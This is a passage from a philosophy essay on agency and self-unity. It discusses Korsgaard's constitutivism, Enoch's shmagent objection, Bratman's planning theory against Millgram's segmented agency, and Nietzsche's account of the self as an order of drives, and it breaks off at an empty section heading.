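If a Spartan attacks an Athenian, Sparta has gone to war only if he is a soldier acting under its rulers' direction. In Garnett's modern version of the example, a Canadian pundit who demands that Iran stop developing nuclear technology speaks only for himself, but when Canada's foreign minister makes the same demand, Canada makes it. The minister holds an office, and the rules that make Canada a state allow whoever holds that office to speak for the whole. He needn't be wiser than the pundit or have more supporters.

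Such rules have authority even when their results are bad, because people couldn't act together without some procedure. Korsgaard points out that the winner of an election takes office even if a better candidate lost, and that a jury's acquittal stands even if new evidence later shows the defendant was guilty. If the same holds within a person, a foolish decision can still be hers. The smoker who decides to have just one cigarette is like a state that has declared an unwise war, but if her hand goes to the packet while she is still telling herself no, the craving is like a Spartan who attacks on his own initiative.

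Another of Korsgaard's examples suggests the opposite. She describes a president who goes to war without the congressional approval that the constitution requires, and says that he has usurped congress's role. But his country is still at war. A state can evidently act through an official who breaks its rules, so perhaps a person can act through a craving that she never approved. Garnett adds that the analogy with states does not independently show that people need principles to act. Korsgaard supports that claim with a separate argument about someone who has no principles.

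### The argument against particularistic willing

A maxim, in Kant's sense, is a plan to do a certain act for a certain end, such as taking the stairs to keep fit. Someone who wills this maxim as a universal law regards keeping fit as a reason to take the stairs today and whenever circumstances are relevantly similar. Korsgaard calls such maxims "provisionally universal", because an unforeseen case may show that they need an exception. This requirement is much weaker than morality, since a burglar who makes it a rule to rob only empty houses could meet it.

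To will particularistically would be to will an act for an end on one occasion, with no implications for any other. Korsgaard argues that nobody can do this:

1. A being that identifies only with its incentives (the desires and other motives that prompt it to act), and with no principle for choosing among them, is "a mere heap" of impulses and not an agent.
2. Someone who wills without any general principle identifies only with her incentives.
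3. So someone who wills without any general principle is not an agent.

Particularistic willing, as Korsgaard means it, is hard to illustrate. Chappell suggests a policy of acting on every passing whim. Korsgaard classes this as a universal principle, because anyone who follows it treats all his inclinations as reasons, and a particularistic willer would not have even that policy.

Korsgaard supports the premise about heaps by imagining a person who wants to do two incompatible things and has a principle that favours one of them. If he regards the principle as his own, he can regard the choice as his doing. If he regards it as one more force inside him that happened to strengthen one desire, he has only watched that desire prevail over the other. He must therefore identify with the principle to see himself as the cause of what he does.

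Garnett answers that a higher-order desire would serve just as well. If someone identifies with his desire to be moved by his love of music, that means he doesn't experience the desire as one more force acting on him. Korsgaard might insist that every desire acts on a person from outside and that only principles come from within, but this is what she needs to prove. Her picture of people stepping back from their desires is still controversial. Pendlebury (2025) discusses critics who object that it makes desires look like brute, alien impulses that couldn't be even provisional reasons for acting, though many of these critics doubt that she means this.

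Korsgaard might object that identifying with a higher-order desire starts the regress that Watson found in Frankfurt's theory. Garnett points out that a principle can start the same regress. A man who always puts his career first may one day see this as something his father drilled into him, and he would need a further principle to decide whether to keep it. Korsgaard argues elsewhere that the regress stops at principles that are constitutive of reasoning, as the rules of chess are constitutive of playing chess. Garnett allows that this may be right, but Korsgaard can't assume it here, because she is still trying to show that acting on principle is constitutive of action. In practice, he thinks, people stop reflecting when circumstances press them to act, and they act on something they identify with and haven't yet stepped back from, which could as easily be a desire as a principle.

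Korsgaard could drop the contrast between principles and desires, and require only that a person identify with something general. Garnett's counterexample is Frankfurt's case of a woman deciding whether to give up her child for adoption. She concludes that the reasons favour it, but when the time comes to sign the papers she finds that she can't, although she hasn't changed her mind about the reasons. She wants to keep this child, and she wants that desire to move her now. She needn't want other mothers in her position to do the same, or want to do it again herself with another child. Yet her refusal seems deeply her own, rather than something that merely happened in her.

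In a footnote, Korsgaard considers whether a particularistic willer could distinguish herself from her incentives by thinking of each one, "I am the one who acts on that incentive". She objects that the thought is empty because "that incentive" can only mean the one the person is acting on now. But the mother can say which desire she means. Garnett compares her to a child who wants his blanket and knows that it is a blanket, but won't accept any other, even one exactly like it.

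A better defence would be that the mother's will is more general than it looks. If the agency sent the papers again the next morning, she would presumably refuse again, and if she signed them cheerfully with nothing changed, we would wonder what her refusal had meant. However, this is much less general than treating her love as a reason for anyone in her position. The word "heap" also suits a whole life better than a single choice. Someone who never acted on any principle might be only a series of impulses, but it doesn't follow that a woman with many principles stops being an agent the one time she acts against them.

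Korsgaard (2024), in *How We Can Be Free*, gives another argument for the same conclusion, which she also finds in Kant. To will something is to set oneself to cause it, and causes operate according to laws. Since a free will can't take its law from anything outside itself, it must act on a law of its own. The argument is weakest in its use of "law". A mother's love might lead her to refuse with perfect regularity, which would be enough for a causal law, even if she had adopted no principle. Korsgaard means rational causation, which is more than regularity, but Garnett's example casts doubt on whether rational causes have to be general.

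### How anyone can act badly

If the argument succeeded, it would seem to prove too much. On Korsgaard's reading, Plato counts as action only what comes from the soul's constitution, and then equates such action with just action. Kant equates free action with action on the categorical imperative, the requirement to act only on maxims one can will as universal laws. In both theories, a man who behaves badly seems not to act at all. He is merely moved by his desires, and it is hard to see why anyone should hold him responsible for what results.

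Korsgaard regards this as the main reason to accept the two theories, because it explains why the standards of good action apply to everybody who acts. She illustrates the point with her comparison to houses. A mansion that blocks the neighbours' view of a lake may be bad for the neighbourhood without being a bad house, and a selfish enough owner can ignore the complaint. He can't dismiss the demand that the roof keep out the rain in the same way, because a house just is a shelter for living in. Even the most incompetent builder is doing what a good builder does, but badly, because the only way to try to build a house is to try to build a good one.

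Bad action is similarly a defective attempt at what good agents do. In *Constitutivism and the virtues*, Korsgaard (2019) says that to be an agent is to be "autonomously efficacious". A person can therefore fall short by failing to take the means to her ends, or by letting something in her determine a choice she should have made herself.

This answer requires unity to come in degrees, and Garnett argues that the argument about heaps doesn't allow for that. Either a person identifies with some principle of choice or is a heap of impulses, with "no obvious middle ground". He thinks Korsgaard changes the subject here, from whether someone has a constitution to how good it is. Even a bad constitution provides the unity that Korsgaard needed to rule out heaps. The unity that comes in degrees must be something more, and she needs a new argument to show that agency requires it.

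Garnett's either-or is probably too sharp. In some countries the courts work in the capital but are ignored in the provinces, so those countries have a constitution to some extent. Similarly, a person might make most of her decisions on principle but act on impulse in the evenings. Korsgaard could then say that agency comes in degrees across a month or a life, but not within a single action, because the smoker's reaching for the packet either went through her procedure or didn't.

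The case of Jeremy, the student who never gets round to studying, doesn't supply the missing kind of unity either. Garnett observes that Jeremy has a principle of always acting on his strongest desire. When he would rather have fresh air, he gives up the end of studying, so he isn't failing to pursue an end he still has. A better person could also have a good reason for each interruption and still go home with a headache and nothing done. The book in the window might be a rare edition he has been trying to find for his father, and he might be in love with the friend who invites him to the bar. Unity also can't be a matter of sticking to one's ends, because Korsgaard ranks the single-minded tyrant below Jeremy, and her ideally just person would break a promise if the survival of the world depended on it.

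### Unified and wicked

Korsgaard builds on an argument from Book I of the *Republic*, where Socrates says that a gang of robbers can't achieve anything if its members are unjust to one another. The example supports less than she needs, because the gang has to be fair only to its own members and can treat its victims as it likes. By analogy, a person could be at peace within himself and monstrous to everyone else.

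To exclude him, Korsgaard has to connect unity with morality, and she does this through what she calls public reasons, whose force extends from one person to another. If reasons were private, two people who wanted the same object could each accept that the other had a reason to shoot first, and they would be at war. She thinks someone who treats his reasons as private is also at war with his own future self.

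Korsgaard uses Derek Parfit's example of a young Russian nobleman, a socialist who intends to give the peasants the estates he will inherit. He expects to grow conservative with age, so he signs a contract that only his wife can revoke, and makes her promise not to revoke it even if he asks her to. Korsgaard thinks he is at war with himself, because he treats his future reasons as obstacles and never considers whether they might be good ones. Garnett imagines a different nobleman, who believes that each nobleman ought to provide for his own serfs. That reason is private, but it applies to him at every age, so he can judge his older self by it without accepting that anyone else's reasons have force for him.

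Chappell defends Korsgaard by contrasting fictional villains with real ones. Shakespeare's Richard III and Vito Corleone are frighteningly effective, but Hitler got up at ten, ranted at his generals in the morning and slept in the afternoon, and Himmler spent as much time as he could designing uniforms and medals. Chappell admits that Hitler may have been more effective in the 1930s. But even if every real villain were lazy and disorganised, this would not help Korsgaard much. If unity requires morality, a unified villain is impossible, not just rare, and Richard seems perfectly possible.

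Gauguin is a harder case, because he was not a monster. He left his family to paint in Tahiti, which apparently made his life more unified but wronged the people he left. Chappell suggests that Korsgaard would ask him which Gauguin he thinks is the real one, the husband who made a promise or the painter who regards it as a mistake. Either answer could unify him. A third possibility, which Chappell associates with Martha Nussbaum and Bernard Williams, is that "conflicted is the rational way to be" in some situations, and that a Gauguin who sailed without inner conflict would have missed something.

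### Why be an agent?

David Enoch raises a difficulty that would remain even if agency did require moral principles. *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency* (Ferrero 2009) quotes his description of a "shmagent", who is very similar to an agent but doesn't aim at constituting himself. The shmagent asks, "Perhaps I can't act without aiming at self-constitution, but why should I act?" He is content with "shmactions", which resemble actions in every other way. The rules of chess don't bind someone who is pushing the pieces around for fun. He would need a reason to play chess before they mattered to him, and the rules can't supply one. Enoch thinks the standards of agency can't supply a reason to be an agent either.

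Ferrero replies that nobody can stand outside agency the way one can stand outside chess. Playing chess is a way of acting, and so is giving it up or deliberating about whether to learn it. Someone who reflects on whether to be an agent is asking for reasons and weighing them, which is an exercise of agency. People can stop being agents by falling asleep or by suicide, but a person who decides to do so for reasons is still an agent while he carries out the decision. There may be beings who really are indifferent to agency, but they don't argue, and a shmagent who argues with Korsgaard has already taken up the activity he claims not to care about.

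Ferrero concedes that this doesn't guarantee that agency can justify itself, since an agent might reflect on agency and find no good reason to continue it. *The Shmagency Question* (2015) agrees that philosophers have overestimated Enoch's objection, but argues that both sides have misunderstood why the constitutive norm of agency has authority.

The reply succeeds for agency as Ferrero describes it, the capacity to guide one's conduct by reasons and to exchange reasons with other people, but Korsgaard needs it to succeed for a more demanding kind of agency. A shmagent could admit that he weighs reasons like everyone else and still ask why he should bring his motives under a single constitution. That question doesn't undermine itself, because a person can weigh reasons without being unified in Korsgaard's sense. The mother weighed her reasons carefully before she refused to sign, and the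 smoker had gone over hers all morning before she reached for the packet.

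## Plans, policies and unity over time

Korsgaard holds that people become unified by choosing on principle, while Michael Bratman explains their unity by the plans they make in advance and mostly keep. In *Reflection, Planning, and Temporally Extended Agency* (2000), he observes that besides acting for purposes, adult humans in the modern world reflect on their motives, make plans and see themselves as agents who last through time. He allows that something could be an agent without these three capacities, and asks what planning adds.

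### What an intention does

On Sunday evening the smoker decides to quit cigarettes the next morning. Bratman considers this kind of intention about the future a plan, and he describes what plans do in *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time* (2017).

Her plan settles whether to quit, so she can stop thinking about that and throw out her ashtrays. Like most plans, it leaves a lot open, so it also gives her problems to solve, such as choosing between patches and gum and finding something to do at eleven o'clock when her colleagues go out to the yard. The plan filters the possible solutions too. Going out for just one cigarette would make the break pleasant, but it is incompatible with quitting, so she doesn't consider it. Finally, the plan resists reconsideration. When a meeting goes badly on Tuesday, she doesn't ask herself again whether to quit, though she might if her doctor advised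 her to cut down gradually instead.

People need plans partly because they can't think about everything all the time. Elijah Millgram, in a review of Bratman's *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, gives the example of Timna, who plans to study for the next two hours and so doesn't have to consider films, the gym or a restaurant shift.

Plans can do this only if they meet certain standards, which Bratman calls norms of rationality:

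- Consistency requires a person's intentions to be compatible with each other and with her beliefs. If the smoker also plans to share a cigar with her father at his retirement party on Friday, she has to give up one of the two plans. It isn't enough that she could carry out either of them alone.
- Means-end coherence requires her to intend whatever she believes is necessary for her end. If she thinks she can't quit without patches, she must either intend to get some or stop intending to quit.
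- Stability requires her not to drop the plan while she still believes that her reasons adequately support it.

Desires are under no such pressure.

It is less obvious why she should obey the norms on every occasion. Not reconsidering saves effort overall, but on Wednesday she might have a free hour and a clear head, and thinking again might lead to a better choice. If she refuses to think again just because she has a plan, she is what Millgram calls a "plan-worshipper". Bratman accepts that the general usefulness of planning doesn't fully answer this worry. In *Rational Planning Agency* (2017) he adds that the norms track conditions of self-governance. While the smoker intends both to quit and to smoke on Friday, she has no clear standpoint on smoking by which to govern herself.

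Millgram doubts that this explains the norms. A battalion commander who carries out someone else's orders also needs consistent plans, and if he fails to take the necessary means, he seems to make the same mistake as anybody else.

### Policies about one's own desires

A policy is a plan for a type of occasion, such as taking the stairs whenever there are fewer than five floors to climb. A self-governing policy is about how much weight a person gives her own motives when she deliberates. The smoker might have a policy of giving her cravings no weight when she decides how to spend a break. They may be as strong as ever, but she doesn't treat them as a reason to go outside. On Bratman's account, she identifies with her desire to quit because she has a policy of treating that desire as a reason.

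This looks like Frankfurt's theory with policies in place of second-order desires, and it seems to face the same regress, since she could be detached from her policy too. Bratman replies by appealing to the policy's role in her life. He starts from a view of personal identity that goes back to John Locke, on which a person remains the same over time because her earlier and later mental states are connected. Memories connect her with her past, and intentions connect her with her future, because she later acts on what she decided earlier. Self-governing policies make especially strong connections because they last a long time and regulate many of her other plans. They therefore help to make her the person she is, and Bratman concludes that they have the authority to determine what counts as her own position. If she has a policy of ignoring her cravings, for example, then she herself is committed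 to ignoring them. Because the policy gets this authority from its role in her life, it doesn't need the backing of a further attitude, or of a self that stands behind all her attitudes and chooses between them.

Bratman also adapts a condition from Frankfurt. A policy determines where someone stands only if she is satisfied with it, which for Bratman means that none of her other self-governing policies conflicts with it. Suppose the smoker got her policy of ignoring her cravings from her mother, and also has a policy of disregarding whatever her mother drummed into her. She then has no settled position on her cravings, however long she has had the first policy.

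Some philosophers think that identification takes more than Bratman's conditions. R. Jay Wallace holds that a person identifies with a desire only if she believes she has good reason to act on it. Geoffrey Sayre-McCord and Michael Smith imagine someone who meets all of Bratman's conditions but believes that her desire wouldn't survive rational scrutiny. She doesn't seem to value what she wants. A reviewer of the essay collection *Rational and Social Agency* replies that she may have no view about whether her choice is better than the alternatives. A woman choosing between public service and a life centred on her family may find that neither is better. If she adopts a policy of putting her family first, she can regard that life as fully her own without thinking that people who chose public service were mistaken. This gives Bratman's theory an advantage over Watson's, which bases identification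 on judgements of value and so explains little about cases where a person doesn't judge one option to be better.

Bratman presents this as one model of self-governance. He doesn't claim that every self-governed person must have such policies, and he allows that ideals, such as good citizenship, can play a similar role. The smoker can therefore be acting when her hand goes to the packet while she is still telling herself no, even though she isn't governing herself.

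### Self-governance at a time and over time

Someone governs herself at a particular moment if her standpoint is coherent enough to settle what to do and she acts on that standpoint. Bratman argues that to govern herself over time, she must do this at each relevant moment, and her decisions must be connected in the way that plans connect them. Ulysses managed himself successfully when he had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them, but he was not governing himself while they sang.

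Jean-Paul Sartre described a young man who had to choose between staying with his mother and joining the Free French, and who could not rank the two. Suppose he decides to stay, then reconsiders and decides to go, although nothing has changed. Each decision expresses something he values, so he governs himself both times. But Bratman thinks that switching like this reduces the extent to which he governs himself over time, because the two decisions are not connected. A law student who moves from criminal law to tort law for good reasons governs herself over time to a greater extent, since both decisions are part of her plan to become a lawyer. Bratman therefore accepts something like the graded form of the unity thesis, but only for self-governance over time.

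Bratman supports this by comparing a person at different times with people who act together. If two friends paint a house together, each intends the painting to happen partly through the other's intention, each fits her plans to her friend's, and all this is common knowledge between them. Similarly, a job candidate might decide in the morning how to answer awkward questions that evening. She expects to act on this intention later, and when the time comes she fills in the details to fit it. The builders of a medieval cathedral are an even closer comparison, because each generation could influence only those that followed. Bratman rejects the idea that a person strikes a bargain with her later self, since the earlier self won't be around to respond if the later one breaks it.

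Temptation is a harder case. This morning you resolve to have only one glass of wine at a party tonight. You know that once you are there you will think it better to drink more, and that tomorrow you would regret it if you did. If you keep your resolution, you go against what you then think best, but if you drink more, you abandon your earlier plan. Neither looks like governing yourself over time, although willpower is usually thought to be a good example of it.

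Bratman's solution is that people who govern themselves over time also care about doing so. At the party, this concern favours keeping the resolution. If it matters enough to you, it can change where you stand, so that you also judge it better to stop at one glass. You can then keep the resolution without acting against your own judgement. If other things matter more to you that night, this solution won't work.

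A concern for unity over time should not favour keeping every resolution. In Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, someone will give you a large reward if you intend to drink a toxin that would make you very sick. You get the reward before the time comes to drink, and you keep it whether you drink or not. Drinking would connect your later action with your earlier plan, but it would be pointless. Bratman distinguishes this case from a resolution to stop at one glass by what you would think afterwards. You would be glad to have stopped at one glass but would regret drinking the toxin, so drinking it would not fit with your later attitudes.

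This account of how willpower can sometimes be self-governed is plausible, but it depends on people caring about governing their lives over time. Bratman calls this concern "entrenched, though contingent" in his *Précis of Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*. Millgram doubts that it is even common. The popularity of romances and thrillers suggests that many people long for passion or danger to sweep them away, and people have children and take jobs under capricious bosses, though both make planning harder. These examples show only that people often care about other things more than self-governance. But someone who didn't care about it at all might still stop at one glass because she hates hangovers, and Bratman's explanation would not apply to her.

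### Does what holds a life together speak for it?

Millgram's *Segmented Agency* (2013) gives the fullest case against Bratman. His first objection is that a policy can hold a person together without speaking for that person. A cover holds a book together, but the blurb on it may not match what the author wrote. The police help hold a state together, but they don't speak for it, even when they happen to announce the same thing as the government's spokesman.

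Millgram also imagines spending his summer afternoons on a policy for giving away a fortune he never expects to have. He would favour any institution that let him attach an embarrassing name to his gift, such as the Foolish Professorship of Philosophy. The policy lasts for years, conflicts with none of his others, and would probably guide him out of inertia if the money arrived, but it is still only a daydream. Bratman can answer this fairly easily, because policies are supposed to hold a life together by regulating decisions, and the daydream has never organised anything that Millgram did.

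Christopher Franklin (2016), however, points out in *Bratman on Identity over Time and Identification at a Time* that an unwilling addict's desire for cocaine also connects his earlier and later mental states, yet he is alienated from it. Hinchman (2017), in *What on Earth Was I Thinking*, adds the case of an unwilling addict who plans. This addict's intentions are stable, but Hinchman denies that their stability makes his agency attributable to him.

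Bratman's best reply is that a self-governing policy both connects different parts of a person's life and determines which of her desires count as reasons. The addict's craving and his plan for getting cocaine do only the first. The police don't decide what counts as a reason for the state either. This makes policies a much better candidate than cravings for showing where someone stands, but it doesn't prove that they do.

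Franklin's other example is more damaging to Bratman's theory. Kevin has a policy that weighs against devoting his summer to his family, but in a moment of awakening he judges that this would be best, and he does it. The decision seems entirely his own, much like the refusal of the mother in Frankfurt's example to sign the adoption papers. Bratman's theory therefore doesn't cover everything that people do as themselves, and is a better account of self-governed agency than of full agency.

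### Copied policies and useful conflict

Two of Millgram's objections concern satisfaction, the requirement that a person's policies not conflict with each other. Children copy many of their policies from parents, friends and television, and there is no reason to expect those policies to agree. If Bratman says that people sort them out as they grow up, Millgram replies that this is circular, because Bratman has to explain what makes a policy someone's own before he can say that she did the sorting.

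The circle is less vicious than it looks. A girl might learn from her father never to back down and from her friends never to make a scene, then drop one of these policies because it keeps getting her into trouble. That takes only minimal agency, and if her remaining policies are consistent, they can represent where she stands from then on. Bratman requires only that a given policy not conflict with the person's others. He doesn't require all of a person's policies to be consistent with one another, and Millgram is probably right that few adults meet that standard.

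Another objection, which Millgram takes from the Romantics, is that a person without inner conflict would stop growing. A girl whose policy is never to back down may learn to compromise only because that policy clashes with another she cares about. If so, complete satisfaction would have been bad for her. This counts against treating unity as an ideal at every stage of a life, though it doesn't show that she governed herself while she was torn.

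### The German professor

Millgram regards these objections as preliminary. His main argument starts from the observation that a single person can adapt to several environments, one after another, whereas other species adapt to a particular environment over many generations. Millgram calls these environments niches, and for humans each is usually a social role with its own skills and standards. An academic philosopher learns which journals and departments matter, and can sensibly base plans and policies on that knowledge because those things change slowly. Later she may become a journalist and have to learn again what matters. Millgram calls human agency "segmented" because each stretch of a life has its own set of policies, and usually no policy joins one stretch to the next.

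His central example is a Jewish philosophy professor in 1930s Germany. The professor has three self-governing policies that have served him well. He accepts his doctoral supervisor's advice, doesn't base important decisions on wild rumours, and keeps politics out of career decisions. Then he loses the right to hold an academic post or employ a cleaner, and the state changes his name. His supervisor tells him that times are hard but will improve. He hears rumours about what is happening to Jews whom the authorities have arrested and "resettled", but they sound too outlandish to believe.

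A man's policies all favour staying in his country, but he needs to get out. If he abandoned them and left, people would say he was thinking for himself, perhaps for the first time in years. Yet he wouldn't be following any of his policies, so Bratman's theory can't explain why the decision would be his own. Millgram says that on such a view people can never recognise that they have been wrong "all the way down", including about what would be a good reason to change their minds, and that so deep a change could only be something that happens to them.

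Policies can revise one another, so a policy of thinking again in an emergency might have saved the professor. Millgram answers that even if there were a suitable policy for every situation, there needn't be one policy that suits them all, just as every lock can have a key although no key opens every lock. A policy contains only as much thought as somebody has put into it, so a policy for situations that nobody has imagined would be foolish. The professor might also fail to recognise the emergency, because his existing policies tell him to discount the evidence for it.

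### What Bratman can say

*One Self per Customer?*, a later paper on the disunity of the self, quotes Bratman's reply that a self-governed person who faced such a change would normally draw on "more-or-less methodological policies". The professor might have learned from his academic work to trust an authority less when the authority's predictions keep failing. After three years of hearing that things will soon improve, he could apply this policy to his supervisor. Nobody can prepare a response to something unimaginable, but Bratman's reply is good to the extent that people can be prepared to notice when their expectations have failed.

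This means, however, that the professor's policy about failed predictions now conflicts with his policies of trusting his supervisor and ignoring rumours. He is therefore no longer satisfied with any of them in Bratman's sense, so by Bratman's condition none of them yet represents where he stands. He has to decide between them, and the theory was supposed to explain that decision.

Bratman also argues that without some stable, plan-like commitment, the professor's escape would be good luck rather than self-governance. Michael Brent (2018), in a review of *Rational and Social Agency*, thinks this does not answer the deeper challenge, because the example suggests that a person is distinct from his policies and his other mental states. This does not require a ghostly self, since the person could just be a human being who has those states. Alfred Mele made a similar point about Velleman's smoker.

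In any case, there are possibilities besides luck and policy. The reviewer who defended Bratman against Sayre-McCord and Smith suggests that the professor could act on a judgement that he has been getting things wrong and that a new approach would be better. If he reaches that judgement by thinking about what has happened to him, then leaving because of it is not luck.

A more modest defence of Bratman uses his own distinction between governing oneself at a time and over time. The professor presumably wanted to live, and to protect his family, long before he lost his post. These concerns are part of his standpoint, so he can act on them on the day he decides to leave, even though leaving breaks with policies he has followed for years. Bratman accepts Sartre's thought that a new project can begin as an old one collapses. Bratman could therefore say that the professor governs himself when he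 leaves, but not across his career and escape as a whole. That seems right, and it makes self-governance over time look less important, since the professor would have died if he had maintained it.

The defence is harder to extend to someone who gives up philosophy because she is bored, and had no lasting concern that gave her reason to leave. Millgram thinks that boredom and frustration can signal that it is time to move on. Someone who responds to them may surprise herself and say that the change "just kind of happened", but in his view she may still be acting rationally and governing herself.

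Without further conditions, though, this would count far too many things as self-governance. The smoker's craving also leads her to do something her policies forbid, and she might describe it in the same words. Millgram needs to explain why boredom with a career can be a form of self-governance when a craving for nicotine is not. He admits that he doesn't yet have an account of how this kind of guidance works. The obvious answer is that boredom can be evidence that a career no longer suits someone, whereas a craving is poor evidence that she should smoke. But then self-governance depends on whether she takes the boredom as a reason to leave, which requires some judgement of her own.

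### Between one segment and the next

If no policy joins the parts of a segmented life, something else must make them parts of one life. As a placeholder, Millgram says they all belong to one person who lasts through time. He compares the person to a butterfly, which is the same animal as the caterpillar it came from, though the two are not psychologically continuous. Someone who has forgotten most of her former career and abandoned its standards can still be better off for the change, provided she made it in a way suited to segmented agents.

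Some changes do follow a policy. An employee who is professional at work and affectionate at home may have a standing policy of switching from one to the other on the commute. Millgram treats this as an exception, possible only because the switch is so regular. *One Self per Customer?* argues that wholly separate segments would make coordination very difficult, and describes several looser links between them. People usually change roles smoothly and without thinking. In one role they remain aware of their others, so an entrepreneur's colleagues know that he is also a father. Some occasions mix roles, as when he takes his wife to the office party, and some plans involve more than one role, since he has to leave home in time for work. These links don't require a single story or set of policies covering his whole life.

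These links suit everyday changes of role better than the professor's escape, which happens once and which he has never rehearsed. But the escape needs its own kind of unity. He has to get visas, sell what he can and book a passage for his family, and he can't do this if he intends on Monday to leave and on Tuesday to finish his book in Berlin. His ordinary plans must stay consistent and stable until he gets out, even if he has no settled policies about what will matter to him afterwards. Old habits will also persist for a while. Millgram recognises that when the professor catches himself discounting a warning because it is only a rumour, he has to be able to tell himself that this is no longer his policy. To do that, he must consider his old and new policies together.

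Near the end of his paper, Millgram says that if the usual theories of agency were correct, a person would not be a single agent but "the substrate of a series of them". This would be odd in the professor's case. The agent who followed the old policies would not have left, and the agent with new ones would not exist until later, so no agent would have made the decision that Millgram most admires. It is better to say that one human being made it and was an agent throughout. He needed to stay unified for the weeks of the escape, but he didn't need one set of policies for life.

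## Nietzsche's self as an order of drives

When Millgram's professor decides to leave Germany, he seems to rise above his own habits of trust and caution. Friedrich Nietzsche thought people regularly misdescribe such moments. In his view, a person masters one motive only because another motive opposes it. If he was right, self-control doesn't require anything that governs a person's drives from above. Any unity she has must then come from how her drives are arranged.

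### What a drive is

Naturalists of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries used "drive" and "instinct" to explain behaviour that looks purposeful even though the animal can't know its purpose. Katsafanas (2013), in *Nietzsche's Philosophical Psychology*, repeats one of their examples, a solitary wasp that stores grubs beside its eggs as food for larvae it will never see. Arthur Schopenhauer, who greatly influenced Nietzsche, applied the same idea to people in love. According to Schopenhauer, a drive to reproduce makes a man see a particular woman as someone who will make him happy, and he thinks this is why he wants her.

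Katsafanas argues that Nietzsche's drives are dispositions that produce an "evaluative orientation", a way of seeing things as good or bad, inviting or offensive. For example, an aggressive man might vent the same drive on a driver who pulls in front of him in the morning and on a cashier in the afternoon. Like hunger, the drive can arise without any provocation. It pushes him to be rude, and it also makes him see the cashier's distraction as a snub, so that rudeness seems a fair response.

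In section 119 of *The Dawn of Day* (also translated as *Daybreak*), Nietzsche imagines that someone laughs at us in the street. One man shrugs it off, another picks a quarrel, a third checks his clothes, and a fourth is pleased to have cheered somebody up. Nietzsche argues that each man's reaction depends on which of his drives most needs satisfying at that moment.

In the same section, Nietzsche says that daily experience feeds some drives and starves others, mostly by chance. He therefore compares a person to a polyp, some of whose arms grow while others shrivel. He adds that people can hardly name their drives, let alone say how strong each one is. Korsgaard's agent, by contrast, makes herself into one person by choosing on principle.

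### Self-mastery without a master

Section 109 of the same book lists six ways to fight a violent drive. The smoker could try any of them:

1. She can avoid occasions for satisfying the craving, for example by staying out of the yard at eleven o'clock, so that it gradually weakens.
2. She can satisfy it on a strict timetable, with one cigarette after dinner, and have some peace in between.
3. She can smoke until she is disgusted. Nietzsche warns that this usually ends badly, as when a rider gallops his horse to death and breaks his own neck.
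4. She can attach a painful thought to smoking, such as her friends' contempt, until the thought comes automatically.
5. She can direct her energy elsewhere, either to an exhausting task or to another drive, perhaps by joining a choir.
6. She can weaken her whole body and mind, as ascetics do, and the craving along with them.

Nietzsche then says that she has no power over whether she fights the craving, which method she uses or whether it works, even though the methods read like advice to someone who can choose among them. Her intellect is only the "blind instrument" of a rival drive, which might be love, a desire for rest or a fear of disgrace, and what she takes to be her own complaint about the craving is really one drive complaining about another.

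Nietzsche argues that someone suffers from the violence of a craving only if it obstructs another drive that is at least as strong. A contented smoker may have an equally strong craving and not mind it. So if our smoker is fighting hers, she must already have a second drive opposing it. Suppose it is a fear of disgrace. The fear makes the packet look shameful to her, keeps her thinking about what her friends will say, and leads her to plan how to avoid the yard. If the fear stays strong enough, she stops smoking. We can explain her success without supposing that anything stood above both drives and chose between them.

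The explanation also avoids the regress in Frankfurt's account. Frankfurt had to explain what gives a second-order desire its authority, but a fear of disgrace can outweigh a craving without having any authority over it.

Korsgaard would recognise this as the combat model, and object that one force's victory over another happens in the smoker and is not something she does. Nietzsche sometimes seems to agree, as in section 120, where he tells someone who has no idea what he is doing, "you are being done at every moment". But section 109 doesn't imply that people are passive in this way. If a person is a living body with its drives, there is no one else for the drives' conflict to happen to. As Mele said in reply to Velleman, the agent is just the human being. Someone who accepts section 109 can equally well conclude that self-control is real and that people are wrong only about how it works.

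The phrase "blind instrument" is also too strong. Katsafanas discusses Iris Murdoch's example of a woman who finds her daughter-in-law vulgar and juvenile. The woman admits to herself that she is jealous and may be snobbish, looks again, and gradually comes to see the same behaviour as spontaneous and youthful. Love for her son may have made her look again, but her second view could still be fairer than her first, because a motive can prompt an inquiry without determining its result.

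### What conscious decisions contribute

Scholars disagree about how much influence Nietzsche gives conscious thought. On Brian Leiter's reading, the experience of willing has little or no independent influence on action. Katsafanas (2014), in *Nietzsche and Kant on the Will*, distinguishes two versions of this reading. In the first, drives cause both the decision and the action, and the decision has no effect, just as a falling barometer doesn't cause the storm that follows it. In the second, drives cause the decision, which then causes the action.

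Several passages in Nietzsche support the first version. Section 124 of *The Dawn of Day* compares anyone who says "I will" to a man who steps outside at dawn and says he wills the sun to rise. In *Twilight of the Idols*, one of his last books, Nietzsche writes that the will "no longer moves anything".

If this is right, the smoker's decision on Sunday evening did nothing to make her quit on Monday. Her will could be unified only if her drives happened to push the same way or the same drives repeatedly prevailed. The plans that Bratman relies on would not unify her life. This view is hard to accept, and Nietzsche himself supplied an argument against it. Stern (2015), in *Against Nietzsche's 'Theory' of the Drives*, points to a passage in *The Gay Science* where Nietzsche finds it absurd that animals would have developed something as complicated as consciousness if it served no purpose.

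Katsafanas holds that conscious thought never escapes the influence of drives but can change what they lead people to do, because the effect of a motive depends partly on how a person interprets it. A runner may enjoy a pain that would distress her if an illness caused it. A man who believes that sex is sinful feels shame along with his desire, and if he loses his faith, the shame may fade over the years. Nietzsche thought that such changes were usually slow, and that whole cultures took generations to make them.

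On this reading, Nietzsche rejects the Kantian idea that stepping back from a motive suspends its influence. Katsafanas imagines a jealous man who asks himself whether his jealousy is justified. He remembers that his partner came home late and ended a phone call rather quickly. These seem like good evidence to him only because he is jealous. His jealousy still influences him, even though he has reflected on it carefully.

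A decision therefore adds one more motive to those a person already has. Katsafanas calls this the "vector model", since the action results from the combined force of all these motives. He contrasts it with a "triggering model", in which no desire can move a person until her will consents. On the vector model, an alcoholic who decides not to drink may resist for a while and then drink, because the motive from his decision was weaker than his addiction. In people with strong wills, decisions produce motives strong enough to prevail. Nietzsche's example of such a person is the "sovereign individual", who can make a promise and keep it even when circumstances turn against him.

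This reading allows for unity over time and makes it a matter of degree, since wills can be stronger or weaker. But a strong will is not always unified. Katsafanas also mentions ascetics, who hold themselves to a course against their natural instincts and can be as disciplined and as divided as Plato's oligarchic man. His 2013 essay leaves open how someone whose drives guide her reflection could be more than a "passive conduit" for them.

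### Command and obedience

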